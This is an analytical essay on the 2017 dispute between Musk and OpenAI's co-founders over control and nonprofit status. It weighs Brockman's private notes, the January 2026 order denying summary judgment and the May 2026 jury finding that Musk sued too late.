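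The email also addressed Altman. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that when they were stuck, his answers had proved "deep and correct", but that they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand his "cost function". In machine learning, this is the quantity that training tries to minimise, so they meant that they did not know what Altman was really after. They asked why the title of chief executive was so important to him, given that his stated reasons had changed, whether AGI was truly his primary motivation, and how it connected to his political goals.

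They did not ask whether Altman might one day have too much control, although he evidently wanted the same title as Musk. The difference is understandable, because only Musk was asking for a majority of the seats and the shares. Sutskever later took part in Altman's brief removal in 2023. He testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the removal, which does not suggest that he had been gathering complaints against Altman since 2017.

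Sutskever and Brockman then admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They said they had not pressed Musk on control because they thought their equity was good enough, "so why worry?" They compared this attitude with that of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

The admission counts in their favour because it explains how they could nearly have accepted terms that they then compared to dictatorship, and they would not have written it to flatter themselves. But it also means that money had recently influenced their judgement, and one email does not prove that it had stopped. Brockman's private notes from the same month, quoted by Fortune (2026), contain both motives. Accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" their "ability to choose" and also "the economics".

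They were less accurate about when the worry began. They wrote that they had several important concerns "that we haven't raised with either of you" because they feared damaging the relationship. Yet Zilis had told Musk more than three weeks earlier that one-person control of AGI was their non-negotiable point. The subject was not new to Altman either, since the same email credits him with having "stood his ground" on long-term control while they were ready to "sweep" it "under the rug". They may have meant only that they had never put their concerns to Musk directly or in full. Most likely, they demanded a limit on control in August, dropped the demand as a deal came closer, and returned to it while weighing their final commitment.

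### The replies and the two published versions

Nine minutes after Sutskever's email, Musk replied, "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He said they could do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" paying for them to create a startup. He ended, "Discussions are over." At 3:08 p.m. he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table".

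They had asked for all four of them to meet that day. Musk's reply did not address any of their arguments about control. Testifying about the email in 2026, he told jurors that the others "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously" and really wanted as much of the shares as possible. The first complaint has some basis, because a week earlier he had reason to think they were close to a deal. The second is hard to reconcile with their offer in the email to give up their equity, unless he thought the offer was insincere.

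Altman replied the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", but answered none of their questions. On 22 September Zilis reported to Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and had found their messages inconsistent and at times "childish". Altman had told them he needed ten days away to think about how much he wanted to work with them.

The exchange became public in 2024, when Musk's side filed it as a court exhibit. OpenAI published its own copy that December, with commentary that quotes the warning about dictatorship at length. The questions for Altman and the admission about money appear only in the full email below the commentary. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI argued at the trial that Musk had sued because he could not have unilateral control.

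The court exhibit and OpenAI's copy of the emails differ slightly. OpenAI's copy gives the same time, 2:17 p.m. on 20 September, for all three replies, including the one Altman sent the next day. In the court exhibit, Sutskever writes that he and Brockman were considering their final commitment "given the non-solicit agreement", but OpenAI's copy has "(even the non-solicit agreement)" instead. The first wording suggests that the agreement was a reason to think hard before committing, and the second that they had been willing to sign even that. In both versions, they had been close to accepting Musk's terms the day before.

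## Whether they had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit

On 22 September 2017, two days after the talks broke down, Zilis emailed Musk that Brockman and Sutskever "would like to continue with the non-profit structure". She added that they knew they would have to guarantee that they wouldn't "go off doing something else". Musk replied "Ok" eleven minutes later. Eight years later, his lawyers argued that reassurances like this one had misled him.

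Whether Sutskever and Brockman had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit depends on whether what they said was a commitment, a preference or a present intention. Others may rely on a commitment, so a person who drops it without their agreement has wronged them. A preference is what someone would choose if they could, and a present intention is what they plan to do for now. Either can change without anyone breaking their word. But people can also mislead without promising anything, by saying only true things and leaving out something the listener plainly needed to know.

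Zilis was reporting only that the two men preferred the nonprofit to leaving, now that a for-profit was no longer on offer. They had yet to give the guarantee, which was about staying at OpenAI, not its legal form. Still, Musk could reasonably have concluded that the for-profit was off for the time being. According to a second email from Zilis that day, almost everyone at OpenAI had just heard the same thing.

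The plan to stay a nonprofit depended on donations. Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever believed a serious effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions.

### Musk's terms in October

In early October, according to OpenAI, Zilis told the two men that Musk wanted them to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for some period and signing a non-solicit agreement. They considered this but never accepted. They doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money, and Musk would have been free to start a competitor. They also asked Zilis whether a B-corp with Musk was still possible, and she said Musk had told her it could be, but not for six to nine months.

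OpenAI gave this account in January 2026, while preparing for trial, and published no documents from that October to support it. If it is accurate, Musk did not think he already had a commitment he could count on, since he was still asking for one. He had not ruled out a for-profit himself, either. He had stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million, and OpenAI thinks he might have resumed them if the two had agreed.

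A few weeks later, again by OpenAI's account, Musk called the failure of the for-profit a happy accident, because it could never have raised enough money. He now wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla.

### Brockman's notes of 6 November

Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes through the lawsuit and quoted fragments of them in a court filing. OpenAI responded on 16 January 2026 with longer extracts, though these also have gaps. The entry for 6 November starts with Altman, Sutskever and Brockman discussing Musk's plans for AI at Tesla, then covers a breakfast between Brockman and Sutskever, and ends after a meeting with Musk. Brockman seems to have written most of the lines Musk's side relies on before that meeting, when he was working out what to say.

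After the breakfast, Brockman wrote, "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp", though it was "not super clear how we get there". The first part proves a strong preference, though Musk's lawyers quoted it as proof that his co-founders "secretly had other plans". Sutskever's preference was milder. Earlier in the same entry, he was described as having "some pref for b-corp" but able to "be made happy in the non-profit world". Brockman eventually ranked three options: a B-corp with an appropriate control structure, a nonprofit with a lot of funding, and quitting to do their own thing. That ranking is consistent with what Zilis had told Musk in September, since the nonprofit still came ahead of leaving.

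In the most quoted passage, Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". The next line gives what he thought they should say instead: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". Read in order, the passage shows him deciding not to make a promise he might break, but Musk's lawyers left out that next line and presented the rest as Brockman worrying about how to conceal the plan.

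This fits OpenAI's explanation that the two turned down Musk's October terms because accepting them and then creating a for-profit without his approval would have been deceptive. But those terms do not appear in the published extracts, so it is OpenAI that connects them to this passage.

Another passage supports Musk's case much more strongly. Brockman wrote that he could not see them turning OpenAI into a for-profit "without a very nasty fight", and he expected that Musk would "correctly" accuse them of not having been honest about "still wanting to do the for profit just without him". "Correctly" is hard to explain away, and "still" suggests that they had kept wanting a for-profit after the September reassurance. Brockman also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out".

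OpenAI's explanation does not really cover this passage, which is about hiding what they wanted rather than accepting terms in bad faith. OpenAI also says that the preference for a B-corp was not secret, because Brockman and Sutskever had shared their thinking with Musk and his staff. That may be true of a B-corp that included Musk, but nothing OpenAI published shows that they told him they wanted one without him.

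FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a copy of the judge's January 2026 ruling, describes what they told Musk. According to Brockman's notes, they said they "wanted to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there". Musk was discouraging about the fundraising, saying he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash and that donors would "run to the hills" when they heard $10 billion. But he urged them to try.

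Their statement was true as far as it went, because they did go on to raise money for the nonprofit. But it described only what they intended at the time and left out what they preferred. Musk was the largest donor and a co-chair of the board, so he had a strong claim to know that the people running the laboratory hoped to change its structure and be rid of him. On this evidence, the charge that they failed to disclose those hopes is much stronger than the charge that they broke a promise.

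After the meeting Brockman wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", and that converting to a B-corp without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Brockman was arguing against doing this, though Musk's lawyers quoted the passage as though it were part of the plan. It shows that he felt he owed Musk something, whether or not he had made a promise. Sutskever felt the same. The entry also records him saying that they "morally should not be kicking elon out" and should try to make the nonprofit work.

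In 2019 OpenAI did set up a for-profit without Musk, and moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. Musk had already resigned voluntarily, and the nonprofit kept control. The move therefore differed somewhat from what Brockman had condemned, but it was similar enough for Musk to compare the two.

### The notes about money

Despite his scruples, Brockman wrote days later that "maybe we should flip to a for profit" and that he would like to be making "the billions". He gave these notes the heading "our plan". The heading helps Musk's case because it suggests a decision, although "maybe" suggests that Brockman was still undecided. It is hard to tell how settled the plan was, because OpenAI left this entry out of its extracts and the judge quoted only fragments.

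In September, while Musk's terms were still under discussion, Brockman had asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. According to evidence at the 2026 trial, Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion and Sutskever's about $7 billion.

The stakes are weak evidence of motives in 2017, when nobody could have known what OpenAI would be worth. The September question is better evidence because Brockman wrote it at the time and for himself. It shows that he wanted to get rich, or was at least thinking hard about it, and so had a reason to keep quiet in November. But he could have wanted a billion dollars and also believed, as Sutskever had argued since July, that the laboratory needed far more computing power than donors would pay for. And a motive for breaking a promise is not evidence that he made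 one. There is no comparable private record for Sutskever, whose motives can be inferred only from joint emails and Brockman's notes.

### Trying to remain a nonprofit

Over the winter the founders looked for another way to raise $10 billion and for a time settled on an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. OpenAI says the offering would have involved a for-profit subsidiary, and that Musk agreed to it in mid-January 2018 and told them they had solved the long-term funding problem. On 31 January he wrote that he would not support the offering and that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

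Brockman replied that night that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that to keep it they must try their best to remain a nonprofit. This is the closest either man comes to a promise in the surviving correspondence, but Brockman was proposing a strategy to colleagues, and trying one's best allows for failure. In the same email he told Musk that Altman was working on another fundraising structure, and he invited Musk's comments.

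Brockman may have meant it. Twelve weeks had passed since the November notes, and OpenAI had raised some money in the meantime. But Musk read the advice without knowing that Brockman had recently preferred a B-corp, so it was more reassuring than it should have been.

By 25 March, Zilis was telling Musk that Altman was considering an investment with returns capped at 50 times the original sum. Musk kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020, a total of just under $10 million after he left the board. He gave most of his roughly $38 million before the winter's reassurances, so he could not have relied on them in giving that money. But he could have relied on them in paying the later rent, and he testified that he agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he understood that it would continue as a nonprofit, open-source company.

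### The January 2026 order

In October 2025 OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, arguing that there was "no evidence" that Musk's co-founders had misled him in 2017 (OpenAI, 2025). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers disagreed on 15 January 2026 and sent the case to a jury. She wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" that he had intended to deceive Musk about the nonprofit.

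That statement is much weaker than it may sound, because at this stage a judge has to read the evidence in the way most favourable to Musk, who was resisting the motion, and decide only whether there is something for a jury to settle. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff went further, telling Bloomberg Government that the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of "knowingly false assurances" (*OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*).

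Gonzalez Rogers also read the documents somewhat generously for Musk. In her analysis, she wrote that Brockman could not claim to be committed because that "would be 'a lie'". This left out his condition about doing a B-corp three months later, which she had quoted in full earlier. She treated the September message as Brockman assuring Musk of his commitment, but Zilis had reported only what Brockman and Sutskever would like. Sutskever was not a defendant, and the judge did not analyse his honesty separately.

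The judge also had to consider whether Musk had attached conditions to his donations. His main claim was that he had created a charitable trust, which bound OpenAI to use the money for a particular charitable purpose. He said the conditions were that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it be open source. OpenAI replied that the donations were ordinary gifts for its general purposes, made through intermediaries, and that its tax filings had reported no restricted donations. The judge found a genuine dispute and left it for trial.

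Before the trial began, Musk dropped the claims that would have tested Brockman's honesty most directly. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reported the last of these withdrawals two days before jury selection.

| Claim | What it asked about a promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Express contract | Did the founders make an agreement in so many words? | The judge dismissed it at an early stage |
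| Implied contract | Did their conduct amount to an agreement? | Musk abandoned it in October 2025 |
| Fraud and constructive fraud | Did they mislead Musk, whether by false assurances or by abusing his trust? | Musk dropped both in April 2026 |
| Breach of charitable trust | Did his gifts carry conditions that OpenAI broke? | Too late |
| Unjust enrichment | Did the defendants unfairly keep a benefit at his expense? | Too late |

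Musk said he was streamlining the case. The change also meant that even a complete victory might not have established whether Brockman had lied in November 2017, because a recipient can break a donor's conditions years after accepting a gift without ever having lied.

### The trial and the verdict

Both men testified in May 2026. Brockman's account of the decision not to remove Musk from the board matches the November notes. Sutskever's testimony about computing power supported OpenAI's case that it needed more money than donations could provide, but is irrelevant to whether he and Brockman should have told Musk they wanted a for-profit.

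The nine jurors were advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could reject their findings and decide the case herself. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, they found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. She accepted this at once, saying, "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Michigan Public, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that a written ruling was still to come.

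Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim. He sued in August 2024, so the claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the breach before August 2021. OpenAI could cite plenty of evidence that he did. Altman sent him a summary of the for-profit's terms in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019, and Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

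Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he understood the full extent only in 2023. Altman had told him that investors "should never expect a profit", but the cap on profits was above $250 billion, and the judge had seen no evidence that Altman told Musk the cap was that high. The jurors did not accept that this excused the delay.

They therefore did not decide whether there had been a promise, whether Musk's gifts had conditions attached or what Brockman's notes meant. They also did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire its staff for a rival. If Musk should have known about the for-profit by 2021, that is evidence of what OpenAI disclosed in 2018 and 2019, but not of what Brockman and Sutskever kept from him in 2017.

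Both sides claimed more than the jury had decided. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the Daily Journal that the jury had found Musk's account to be "stories, not facts", though the jurors had answered only questions about timing. Musk was right that he had lost on what he called "a calendar technicality", but in the same post he said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", which no court has found.

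Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. DW reported that the judge had already suggested an appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings. A successful appeal could revive his claims about the charitable trust and unjust enrichment, but not the fraud claims he dropped before the trial.
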